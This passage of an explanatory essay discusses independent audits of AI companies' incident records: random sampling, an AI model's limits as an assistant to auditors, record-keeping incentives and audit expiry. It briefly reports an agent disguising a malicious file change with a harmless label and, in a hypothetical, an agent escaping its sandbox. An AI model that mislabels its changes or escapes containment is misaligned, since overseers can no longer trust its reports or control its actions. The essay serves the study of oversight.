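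Six auditors can still learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose a company closed 2,000 incidents as minor in a year. If the auditors reread 300 of them, chosen at random, and find none that deserved a higher grade, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 2,000, or about 20 incidents, did. They couldn't rule out that the year's worst incident was one of those 20. The calculation also wouldn't be valid if the company chose which 300 they read.

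AI systems can do some of the reading, but they cannot yet replace auditors. The researchers at OpenAI delegated most of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies made up about 5% of the attacking agents. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent had given a malicious file change a harmless-looking label. METR found no instance of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

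Audits may also lead staff to write less down. A manager who knows that METR can read the company's chat may raise an awkward incident in person instead. Evidence from Gujarat gives some support for this worry. About three in ten plants there filed no audit report in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants under the old rules seem to have been among them. An auditor can treat a missing record as a finding. If the log shows an upload and no report mentions it, the company should have to explain why.

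The last objection is that a weak audit is worse than none, because people trust it. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted auditors to have the kind of access that American air crash investigators have, by law if necessary. METR stated the limits of its inquiry near the beginning of its report, but many people will know only that independent experts investigated.

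Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state its scope and level of assurance, and expire when its assumptions no longer hold. They also want a serious incident to trigger a new review. If the invented company had passed an audit in March, its certificate would have expired under these rules when an agent got out of the sandbox, but only if someone had told the auditor about the incident.
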